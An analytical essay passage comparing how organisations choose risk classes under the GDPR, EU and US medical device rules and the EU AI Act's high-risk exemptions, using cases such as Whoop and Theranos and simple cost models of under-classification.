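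Assessments may become easier at the same time. In April 2026 the board adopted a common template, which the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) presents as a way to make compliance easier. According to the EDPB, a public consultation ran until 9 June, after which the national authorities were to start adopting the template, either as their only one or as a model for their own. This should encourage organisations that now skip assessments to do them, but it may also lead cautious ones to write more unnecessary assessments, much as Takáts expects cheaper reporting to increase the number of useless bank reports.

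The June draft doesn't change Article 36, and an organisation couldn't use either list to determine whether the risk is still high after safeguards. But the draft calls for a common method of carrying out assessments. If that method set out how to rate the remaining risk, an organisation would find it harder to simply change a "high" rating to "medium".

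## Classification by stated purpose: medical devices

The class of a medical device depends first on what its maker says it is for. A maker that wants a lower class may only have to change a sentence in the instructions, whereas an organisation that wants a lower data protection rating has to change an estimate of risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the intended purpose governs how all 22 classification rules apply. If several rules fit the same purpose, the strictest one decides the class.

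| Class | Examples | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wound dressings that only cover or absorb | Usually none |
| IIa | Devices that record X-ray images | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews a sample of its technical files |
| IIb | Condoms, blood bags | The same, usually with a larger sample |
| III | Breast implants, automated defibrillators | The notified body reviews the file of every device |

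The maker's own declaration is enough for most class I devices, but if a device is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, a notified body checks that aspect.

Moving from class I to class IIa therefore costs a maker more than moving from class IIa to class IIb, because a maker in class IIa already has a notified body and an audited quality system. If companies choose classes to save money, most disputes should be about whether a product belongs in class I, as the dispute over the Hamburg skin app was. Notified bodies review the class of the products they examine, but a maker that has chosen class I usually has no notified body to correct it.

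### How Rule 11 moved software out of class I

Under the EU's previous device law, most stand-alone software belonged in class I. Britain still uses the older test, and its official guidance puts symptom checkers in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which moves them to class IIa.

The current regulation has applied since May 2021. Its Rule 11, at issue in the Hamburg case, is broader. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and in class III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

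Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a decision could cause, without regard to how likely that harm is. Read literally, it could put a lot of software in class III, since a wrong decision about a mole or a headache occasionally leads to death.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that the rule leaves virtually no medical software in class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that the rule has affected even most apps that help patients manage their own condition. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a group of national regulators, revised its non-binding guidance on the rule, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The consultancy OpenRegulatory noted that the new version included a new example of class I software, but still called the situation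 for such software "a mess".

Medical apps that were lawfully in class I under the old law but need a higher class under the new one can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers applied to a notified body in time and don't significantly change the product. A researcher who counts class I apps in an app store would therefore find some that are waiting for a certificate rather than classified by mistake. The limit on changes also gives makers a reason to postpone improvements.

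### The American system

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers can sell most class I devices without a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA clears most class II devices for sale once the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval, which requires more evidence.

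The FDA has assigned a class to each type of device, so an American maker has less freedom to choose between classes. More often, the maker decides which type its product matches, or whether the product is a device at all. The FDA's online *Digital Health Policy Navigator* helps software developers work this out. A maker can avoid device regulation by selling a low-risk product for "general wellness", such as a sleep tracker. The FDA also publishes examples of software that may meet the legal definition of a device but for which it doesn't enforce the requirements.

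After a product is cleared, its maker decides whether a change needs a new clearance. A change needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. Otherwise the maker keeps its reasons on file. For software, FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* confirms that minor, iterative changes don't require the agency to review the product again. This is practical for a program that is updated every week, but many minor updates can together change the product substantially.

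Olympus redesigned a duodenoscope, a flexible tube with a camera that doctors pass down the throat, and began selling the new version in 2010 without a new FDA clearance because it believed it didn't need one. The FDA later disagreed. It cleared a modified design in January 2016, after hospitals had traced outbreaks of drug-resistant infections to duodenoscopes. The outbreaks don't prove that Olympus made its decision in bad faith, and duodenoscopes from other makers also spread infections.

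### One symptom checker, described three ways

Suppose a company has written a program that compares a user's symptoms with 300 conditions and gives each condition a score. A 58-year-old man types in chest pain and shortness of breath. The company could show and describe the result in at least three ways.

| Description and output | Britain | EU, current Rule 11 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
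| "Health information": articles on every matching condition, in alphabetical order | Unlikely to be a device | Probably not a device | Probably not regulated in practice |
| "Symptom guide": a list of likely conditions and advice on when to see a doctor | Probably a device, in class I unless it allows direct diagnosis | Class IIa or higher | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
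| "Digital diagnosis": the most probable condition, by name | Class IIa | Class IIa or higher | Probably a device that needs FDA review |

The British entries follow the guidance on *Symptom checkers*, under which an app for the public may count as allowing direct diagnosis even if its diagnosis is only indicative. A claim that the app can do a clinician's diagnostic work has the same effect. The American entry for the symptom guide comes from FDA's list of software it does not actively regulate, which includes checklists of common symptoms that produce a list of possible conditions.

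All three versions calculate the same 300 scores, but they differ in more than wording. Alphabetical order makes the app much less useful to a man with chest pain, who has to scroll past asthma to reach heart attacks. If the company accepts that loss of usefulness to stay out of the higher class, it has lawfully redesigned its product. It under-classifies if it shows the most probable condition first and still calls the result "health information".

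### How far a maker's wording counts

The EU's highest court has given considerable weight to what makers say their products are for. BioSemi sold a system that records brain activity and said it wasn't for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that the system was a medical device and should have been certified as one. In November 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a product for investigating bodily processes is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A brain recorder for psychology laboratories can therefore be outside medical device law, even if a hospital could use the same machine.

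The FDA gave less weight to the maker's wording in its dispute with Whoop, which sells a fitness band. In 2025 Whoop offered a model called the MG, short for "medical grade", that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each day. The company told the FDA that this feature was for wellness, not for diagnosing disease, and therefore wasn't a medical device.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July after two meetings with the company, rejected this argument. The agency judges intended use from what a company says about its product and how it designs and sells it. It considered blood pressure "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high or low blood pressure. The feature also displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and Whoop promised "medical-grade" insights on its website. Disclaimers didn't outweigh this evidence, and some wearers were already using the feature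 to monitor their hypertension. The FDA also argued that the feature wasn't low-risk, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needs treatment.

In its warning letter, the FDA threatened seizure, an injunction and fines. According to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025), Whoop said in August that it would not disable its blood pressure feature.

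On 6 January 2026 the FDA changed its policy. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives the example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, and treats it as a low-risk wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values. On 17 June the agency closed the Whoop case. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) gives as reasons the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the feature and its labelling. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* (2026) reports that Whoop had trained its model on over 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings.

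It's hard to call Whoop's decision a clear case of under-classification. The FDA said in 2025 that the feature was a device, but no court ruled on it, and in 2026 the FDA said only that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for the modified version. There is some evidence that Whoop classified the feature strategically, since it sold the band as "medical grade" while telling the FDA that the feature wasn't medical. But it argued its case openly and didn't hide what the feature did.

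Other companies may conclude from the case that they should wait before removing a feature. A company that had removed its feature in July 2025 would have lost months of sales to a rival that kept its own. If a company expects the authority to relax the rule before punishing anyone, its expected sanction falls and its classification cut-off rises.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

The new wellness guidance makes it harder for a product with medical advertising to qualify as a wellness product. A product doesn't qualify if its advertising, labelling or screens claim "medical grade" accuracy, refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or tell the user to take a particular clinical action. It can suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is unusual, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA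 Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the guidance covers wearables but doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products.

On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps health professionals make decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes to both documents without first asking for public comment. The FDA issued a version of the decision software guidance with a minor correction, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January.

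By law, such software isn't a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

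The FDA considers software to fail the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instead of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance pairs examples of software against which the FDA will and won't enforce the rules.

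| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | The FDA still regulates the software |
|---|---|
| It predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| It recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| It summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | It also analyses the image itself |
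| It recommends a type of care for chronic back pain | It does so for acute back pain after an injury |

An inspector can check whether a program analyses images by looking at its inputs. The first and last pairs depend more on the stated purpose. A maker could describe its program as a predictor of long-term heart risk even though it expects emergency doctors to use it to decide whom to treat tonight.

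A symptom checker for the public can't qualify under the four criteria, because software that makes recommendations to patients is a device. Its maker has to rely on the FDA's choice not to enforce the rules. The FDA can reverse that choice, a risk that a company with a clearance doesn't take.

### Two disputes over the lowest class

Theranos, an American blood-testing company, collected drops of blood in a tiny container it called a nanotainer. It treated the container as a class I device that didn't need clearance. FDA inspectors visited in August and September 2015 and concluded that it was a class II device, which Theranos was shipping between California, Arizona and Pennsylvania without clearance. The company stopped using the container for all but one of its tests.

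In January 2022, a jury convicted Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of deceiving investors about the company's technology and business. The conviction doesn't establish why the company had earlier chosen class I for the container, or whether that choice was part of the deception.

In Britain, Babylon Health sold a symptom-checking chatbot as a class I device. David Watkins, a cancer doctor, published conversations in which it seemed to overlook possible heart attacks. The British regulator told him in December 2020 that it shared his concerns, and it acknowledged gaps in the rules for such chatbots. Babylon collapsed in 2023 without a public ruling on the chatbot's class.

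Bad advice doesn't prove that a product is in the wrong class, because a class IIa app can give bad advice too. If the chatbot only directed users to suitable care, it might not have been a device under the British guidance. If it gave them an indicative diagnosis, class IIa would have been more appropriate. The same chatbot could do both in one conversation.

### Why a maker may want the higher class

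A maker that wants to sell to hospitals or insurers may gain more from stating a medical purpose than the higher risk class costs it. Germany's public health insurers pay for certain apps that doctors prescribe, but only if the app is a medical device. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays for remote patient monitoring only if the equipment meets the legal definition of a device.

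These payments give makers more reason to seek medical status than a high class. Until 2024, the German scheme accepted only apps in classes I and IIa, so a maker whose app moved from class IIa to class IIb lost access to the insurers' money. A maker whose app was near the border between the two classes had a reason to describe it more modestly until Germany opened the scheme to class IIb.

Some companies have sought a review they could have avoided. When Theranos asked the FDA to clear its herpes test, the agency generally didn't enforce device rules for tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. Theranos obtained clearance in July 2015 and publicised it as proof that its technology worked. It thus sought a review that would impress customers and investors, but avoided one for a container that few of them would have asked about. Whoop, too, had FDA clearance for its band's heart-rhythm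 feature, but sold the same band's blood pressure feature as a wellness feature.

The commercial value of a medical claim can also encourage under-classification. In an invented example, the maker of the symptom checker would earn an extra €200,000 by advertising it as a diagnostic tool, and a class IIa certificate would cost €150,000. If the maker advertises it this way and gets the certificate, it gains €50,000. If it instead declares the tool class I and has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost it €500,000, its expected gain is €150,000.

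If buyers ask to see the certificate, however, a maker without one loses the extra €200,000, and the honest choice is the most profitable. Hospitals are more likely to ask than people who download an app. Britain's National Health Service, for instance, uses its standard questionnaire for digital products to ask suppliers of medical devices about their registration. We therefore expect more under-classification in products for the public than in products for hospitals. Babylon and Whoop both sold to the public, but two well-known disputes are too few to test this.

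None of these commercial reasons necessarily leads to over-classification. Notified bodies don't certify ordinary class I devices, so a maker that wants a certificate has to state a purpose that belongs in a higher class. If the product really serves that purpose, the higher class is correct. Over-classification is more likely where the law is unclear, for example if the maker of a messaging app for doctors reads the Hamburg judgment and applies for a class IIa certificate as a precaution. The notified body could tell the maker that the certificate is unnecessary, but it would then lose the fee.

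### The same software in different classes

The best test would compare the classes that several makers have given to near-identical software, as Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates for the same loan. Such comparisons seem to be rare. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger came close in a 2021 study of medical devices based on AI. Of the 124 devices they identified on the market in both the United States and Europe, 80 had reached Europe first. This may mean that European approval was easier to get, but makers may have had other reasons to start there. The data are from 2015 to 2020, when the old European rules still put much software in class I.

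A device can be class I in Europe and class II in the United States without either classification being wrong, since the two systems define their classes differently. Comparisons within the EU are more promising. Makers now have to enter the risk class of new devices in a common EU database, so a researcher could collect all symptom checkers and compare their classes. The stated purposes would also have to match. If one maker promises a diagnosis and another only information, both classes could be right, and the researcher would have to use the apps to find out whether they do different things.

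### The proposed revision of Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025). The rule would put medical software in class I unless one of three exceptions applies. The exceptions depend on how serious the patient's situation is and on whether the software's output drives the patient's care or only informs it.

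Lawyers disagree about what this would change. Gleiss Lutz expects class I to become the general rule, which it calls a fundamental change. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro* also expects lower classes for certain software. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above.

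The wording allows both readings because the third exception puts software in class IIa if its output is for a disease "in a non-serious situation". The first two exceptions cover critical and serious situations, so if every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, hardly anything is left for class I. On the more generous reading, each exception first covers software that itself diagnoses or treats, then adds software that does less in a more serious situation. The classes would then be as follows.

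| What the output does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives care | IIb | IIa | I |
| Informs care | IIa | IIa | I |

On this reading, a symptom checker for colds that only informs the user could return to class I, but one that also covers chest pain could not. Makers would have a new reason to say that an output informs care rather than drives it, or that a situation is non-serious. Under the stricter reading, describing a situation as non-serious could lower the class only to IIa, which would still require a notified body.

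Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025) adds that a wider class I could reduce the number of AI devices that count as high-risk under the AI Act. A maker whose device fell into the lower class would then avoid both the duties of a higher device class and those for high-risk AI.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Council presidency published a progress report on 5 June 2026. Governments supported the aims but had more work to do before they could agree on a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). Parliament's public health committee is responsible for the proposal (Council of the EU, 2026). Makers must follow the current Rule 11 until a new one takes effect.

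According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal would also give the European Medicines Agency a role in coordinating national authorities' classification decisions. That could help a manufacturer whose product one country puts in class I and another in class IIa. It would do less to uncover misclassifications that no authority has questioned.

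## Self-declared exemption: high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. Whether a medical device needs that assessment can depend on its class, so the class can also determine whether the AI inside it is high-risk. The second applies to particular uses named in Annex III, in eight areas that include employment, education and law enforcement. Providers can declare their own systems exempt only under the second.

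### When a product law decides

The European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that, on the product route, the AI Act builds on a product's risk classification under its own law and doesn't change the product's risk profile. Most class I medical devices need no outside assessment, so AI in them isn't high-risk on this route, while AI software in class IIa or above is. If the Hamburg skin app had used AI to suggest diagnoses, the outcome of the dispute over whether it "provides information" would have determined its status under both medical device law and the AI Act.

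This gives the maker more to gain from a low device class. In a hypothetical example, a class IIa certificate costs €150,000, the AI Act's duties add €100,000 and the expected sanction is €500,000. The maker's classification cut-off rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so it will choose class I in more of the doubtful cases, unless breaking two laws also brings a larger sanction. A class I device can still be high-risk under the Act, though, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, whatever their device class.

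A manufacturer can't leave the high-risk category by choosing an easier procedure. Some product laws let a company check its own product if it follows official technical standards, and otherwise require an outside body to check it. In the European Commission's draft, toys covered by this kind of rule stay high-risk even if the manufacturer checks them itself.

The stated purpose also matters less here than it does for medical software. A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the Commission's draft, the provider has a high degree of control over the first test and less over the second. In the draft's example, AI that saves fuel in a household gas appliance has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating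 isn't one, because a malfunction would mean a cold room or a higher bill.

### A hiring tool and the four exempting conditions

Annex III lists AI systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Article 6(3) lets the provider of such a system declare it exempt if it meets one of four conditions. The table applies the European Commission's draft guidelines to several versions of a hypothetical company's CV-reading software.

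| Condition | A version that could be exempt | A change that would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It converts CVs to one format and marks exact duplicates | It labels CVs "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | It finds contradictions in a recruiter's finished report | It proposes a substantially different result |
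| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | It shows that one department's past decisions differed from company practice | It proposes new decisions based on the old ones |
| It performs a preparatory task | It sorts degrees into standard categories | It scores how well each applicant fits the job |

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, but the Commission wants authorities to read all four narrowly. It also considers the list complete, with no separate test of whether a system is dangerous, so a harmless tool that meets none of the conditions is still classified as high-risk.

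Adding a human reviewer doesn't lower a system's risk class. The European Commission classes a tool that lists the "top 5" applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because the tool's evaluation only has to influence the decision appreciably. An employer can fall outside New York's hiring law by telling recruiters to give the software's score less weight, but that wouldn't exempt the same tool in the EU.

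A small difference in design can determine whether a system is exempt. A program that drafts a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, it loses the exemption because it influences who can get the job.

A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as how well they are likely to perform at work. CVs are personal data, so almost any tool that scores or ranks applicants profiles them. The rule also protects recruiters, so software that looks for unusual hiring decisions could be exempt under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics.

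The profiling bar settles many cases, but some remain doubtful. Suppose the CV software highlights every passage that mentions a skill from the job advertisement. It gives no score, but a busy recruiter may skip the CVs with few highlights. The provider could describe this as searching, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a preparatory task. An authority could reply that the software assesses how well each applicant matches the job.

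### What the provider has to put on record

Under the European Commission's draft, a provider claiming an exemption should state in its required written assessment the tool's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider of a ranking tool would have trouble answering the last point truthfully, and a false answer could later help an authority prove intent.

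A provider can avoid the assessment and registration in the EU database by deciding that Annex III doesn't cover its tool at all. The Commission accepts, for example, that software showing an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use. A provider that wrongly puts its ranking tool in this group documents nothing and doesn't register the tool, so it won't appear in the database. Exporters who wrongly label a controlled program EAR99 are likewise absent from the annual encryption report.

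Customers have little reason to object when a supplier declares its system exempt. An employer that uses an exempt tool avoids the duties of a high-risk system's user, including the duty to tell applicants that the tool is being used. The Commission encourages buyers to look up a supplier's exemption in the database, but some may choose a supplier because it claims one. Applicants who don't know about the tool are unlikely to complain, so wrong exemptions are less likely to be discovered.

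### How the registration duty survived

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption and would have treated every listed use as high-risk. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a provider seeking an exemption should notify an authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act dropped this check and lets providers assess their own systems, but requires them to document the assessment and register the system.

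In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives excessive compliance burden as the reason. The registration form itself can't have been much of a burden, because providers must write the exemption assessment anyway. They may have been more concerned that authorities, journalists and rivals would see which tools they had declared exempt.

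Parliament and the member states' governments both restored the duty, according to A&O Shearman. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the 16 June 2026 vote on the final text as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining.

The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But the regulation shortens the registration form, so a provider no longer has to summarise why it considers its system exempt or list the member states where it sells the system. It still has to give the system's purpose and name the condition for exemption it relies on.

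The shorter form makes doubtful exemptions harder to find. An inspector could have read the summaries and started with the least convincing ones. Now the inspector has to choose based on the providers' own descriptions of purpose, and then request the full documentation. A Spanish authority also can't tell from the form whether a provider sells the tool in Spain.

### What a wrong exemption could cost

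When an authority reclassifies an exempt system as high-risk under Article 80, the provider faces a fine if it complies too late or misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. This protects honest providers but weakens deterrence. If an authority can't prove intent, discovery mainly costs the provider the compliance work it had to pay for anyway, plus any disruption to sales. If complying with the higher class costs €400,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, discovery would have to cost more than €4 million before the higher class became the cheaper choice, even for a provider certain it belonged there. Authorities may take a stricter view and fine providers for failing to meet the high-risk duties in the first place, but no one has tested this yet.

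The 2026 amendment also lowered the maximum fine for "small mid-caps", companies that are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones but have fewer than 750 employees. Most breaches of a provider's duties carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now whichever is lower, as it already was for small and medium-sized companies.

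Suppose a small mid-cap has a turnover of €100 million. Its maximum fine has fallen from €15 million to €3 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, its expected fine is now at most €300,000, less than the tier cost of €400,000. The fine alone is therefore no longer enough to make the company choose the higher class, even if it is certain that class is correct. Before the change, the fine was enough if the company was fairly sure. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum fine is €60,000.

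Compliance may also become cheaper. The amendment lets most small and medium-sized companies meet some of the quality management system requirements in a simplified way, which only the smallest companies could do before. The only technical standard published so far, in October 2026, also covers quality management systems, according to the European Parliament. Setting up such a system was the largest item in the €400,000 estimate, so the actual cost of being in the high-risk tier could be much lower for a small provider.

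Large AI developers face a stronger regulator. If a company such as Google or OpenAI sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the tool. The office can enter business premises, examine records and question staff, which could help it establish what a company knew. It can also fine these companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, so it may not need to prove intent. A start-up that builds the same tool on someone else's model would normally answer to a national authority.

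### The new dates and a reason to launch early

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI on the product route. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

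The European Union clarified in July that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt from the high-risk duties. A provider that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers without taking on those duties, while a provider that launches the same tool in January 2028 has to comply from the start.

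This is a lawful way to postpone the cost of the high-risk tier, not a misclassification. But it gives providers a reason to launch early. Because software changes often, they must also judge whether each update to their own product is a significant change, and they have a reason to call it minor. Makers of older medical apps face a similar choice while they wait for a certificate.

### Stated purpose, contractual exclusions and AI agents

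A general-purpose assistant can write poems and summarise meetings but also rank applicants, so its risk class depends heavily on which uses the provider promotes or excludes. Under the European Commission's draft, everything the provider tells customers counts, including instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

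A company can't exclude high-risk uses just by prohibiting them in its contract. Suppose it sells a chatbot to HR departments. Its terms of service prohibit using the chatbot for recruitment, but its website shows a manager asking the chatbot for the three best applicants. The Commission would treat the chatbot as high-risk because the company promotes the prohibited use. The FDA reasoned similarly when it discounted Whoop's disclaimers about blood pressure.

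A clear and consistent exclusion of high-risk uses protects a chatbot's provider. An employer that ignores the exclusion and turns the chatbot into a recruitment tool can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's amended rules, a company that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk doesn't have to give the new provider documentation. An exclusion can thus move the classification decision from a software company with lawyers to an employer that may not know about Article 6.

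The draft also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps and may work with one another. Suppose a provider divides its hiring tool into four agents. One extracts information from CVs, one writes interview questions, one scores the answers and one invites the highest-scoring applicants. The extraction agent might be exempt on its own. But if the agents together influence who gets the job, the European Commission treats them as one high-risk system, so that a provider can't escape the rules by splitting its product into parts that look harmless.

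A part of a larger system can still be exempt if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision. A calendar agent that invites only people whom a recruiter has already chosen would probably qualify. A hiring process that an employer assembles from four companies' agents is harder to classify. Each company could honestly regard its own part as exempt, and might not know what the others do. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided among suppliers.

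This guidance is not final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had not published one by early December. A provider that classifies a tool now may have to reconsider its classification if the examples change.

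### How often people choose the wrong class

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so little is known about how companies classify their own systems in practice. Some have presumably done so in preparation, but they don't yet have to register the result or defend it to an authority. The available evidence comes from experiments and surveys, most of it based on earlier drafts of the Act.

In *Tough Decisions?* (Hanif et al., 2023), 16 people classified AI systems under a draft of the AI Act. On clear cases, 65.6% of answers were correct without help and 71.9% with a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a risk class. On hard cases, participants often disagreed with one another.

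With so few participants, the improvement could easily be due to chance. The percentages match a difference of only two answers, for example 21 versus 23 correct out of 32. The error rate is more informative, because about a third of the unaided answers were wrong even though the cases were clear and the participants had no product to sell. If real providers make similar mistakes, an authority will find many systems that were misclassified by mistake rather than strategically.

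The accuracy rate alone doesn't show whether people tend to choose too high or too low a risk class. The participants also worked without the final text or the Commission's examples, which might have helped them. A larger study by Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) included 78 practitioners but didn't score the accuracy of their classifications, so it can't replace the earlier rate.

appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, looked at actual business uses. In a 2023 study of 106 AI systems used in companies, it put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in a lower class. For the remaining 40%, the class was unclear. Depending on how companies resolved the doubtful cases, anywhere from 18% to 58% of these systems could have ended up as high-risk.

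This range is more useful than either figure alone, because a company's incentives matter most when a system's class is unclear. The share of systems that companies declare high-risk should be nearer 58% if they fear sanctions and nearer 18% if they mainly want to avoid the duties. But appliedAI's sample wasn't random, and the final exemption and the draft guidelines have since settled some questions that were open in 2023.

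In an earlier appliedAI survey, about a third of 113 AI start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15% of AI systems. Some may have been overcautious. Others may have wanted to show that the proposed law was too burdensome, and they took on no duties by saying it would apply to them. Start-ups that sell AI may also build riskier systems than the average company uses. The survey therefore can't establish that start-ups would over-classify their systems once a high-risk classification brought real duties.

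A better test would ask volunteers and companies that sell similar products to classify the same systems, then compare both groups' answers with an expert panel's. The volunteers' errors would show how confusing the rules are. If the companies chose too low a class much more often than the volunteers, self-interest would likely explain it, though the companies might also know more about what such products do.

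### Is the exemption too generous or the category too broad?

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, criticises the exemption in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) and argues more generally that the Act leaves too much to companies' assessments of their own systems. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian examine how companies could exploit the Act's categories, and use the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Splitting a hiring tool into several agents could fall in this area, at least until a court rules on the Commission's reading.

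In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Martin Ebers argues that the Act fixes its risk categories in advance, without enough evidence about actual risks and without weighing them against the benefits. He thinks this can lead to too much regulation. A small charity's tool for ranking volunteers and a large employer's tool for ranking thousands of applicants could both be classified as high-risk, although a mistake by the large employer would affect many more people.

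Ebers and the critics of the exemption can both be right, since the list may cover many harmless systems while the exemption excludes some dangerous ones. Even if the high-risk category is too broad, a provider that follows its rules for a harmless ranking tool has not over-classified the tool if an authority would also have classed it as high-risk. Ebers's complaint is about how broadly legislators defined the category, while Wachter's is largely about who decides whether a system belongs in it.

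In its draft guidelines, the Commission reads the listed uses broadly and the exempting conditions narrowly. This leaves providers less room to declare a risky tool exempt, but it also keeps more harmless tools in the high-risk category. The guidelines won't stop a provider that ignores them and expects no inspection.

The Commission can change the conditions without a new law. According to the European Commission's Article 6 page, it can add a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and must delete one if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. Inspections of registered exemptions could supply some of that evidence. For instance, if many ranking tools were registered as "preparatory tasks", the Commission would have a reason to tighten or delete that condition. But inspectors would also have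 to look outside the database for tools whose providers had decided that Annex III didn't apply.

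## When each direction dominates, and what this predicts for AI capability thresholds

Authorities haven't yet enforced the AI Act's rules for listed uses, but we can already compare the incentives those rules create with those under the other three regimes. In the cost model, the factor in the first row of the table pushes companies towards the lower class, and the factors in the next three rows push them towards the higher one. A vague boundary gives a company room to act on either kind of pressure, and a company that can change the facts that determine its classification may be able to reach a lower class lawfully. The GDPR has two columns because organisations make two decisions under it.

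| | Export controls | GDPR: writing an assessment | GDPR: consulting the authority | Medical devices: class I or IIa | AI Act: listed uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier cost | A wait for a licence, for some sales | Some staff time | Months of delay | A notified body's fee, and a wait | Possibly hundreds of thousands of euros |
| Chance of discovery | Probably low, but higher for large exporters | Low | Low | Higher where rivals can sue | Open: no inspections yet |
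| Sanctions (all for too low a class) | Very heavy | Usually light | Usually light | Loss of sales until certified | High maximum, but perhaps no fine for an honest mistake |
| Benefits of the higher class | Few | A document to show an inspector | General advice | Insurers' payments, hospital customers | Open |
| Clarity of the boundary | Clear for numerical limits, less so for military items | Fairly clear | Vague | Vague for software | Vague for many systems |
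| Can the company change the facts? | By redesigning the product | By changing the project | By adding safeguards | By changing the purpose | By changing the purpose or the function |
| Direction the evidence supports | Open: nobody counts classes that are too high | Too high at some organisations, too low at others | Too low | Too low, often by mistake | Open |
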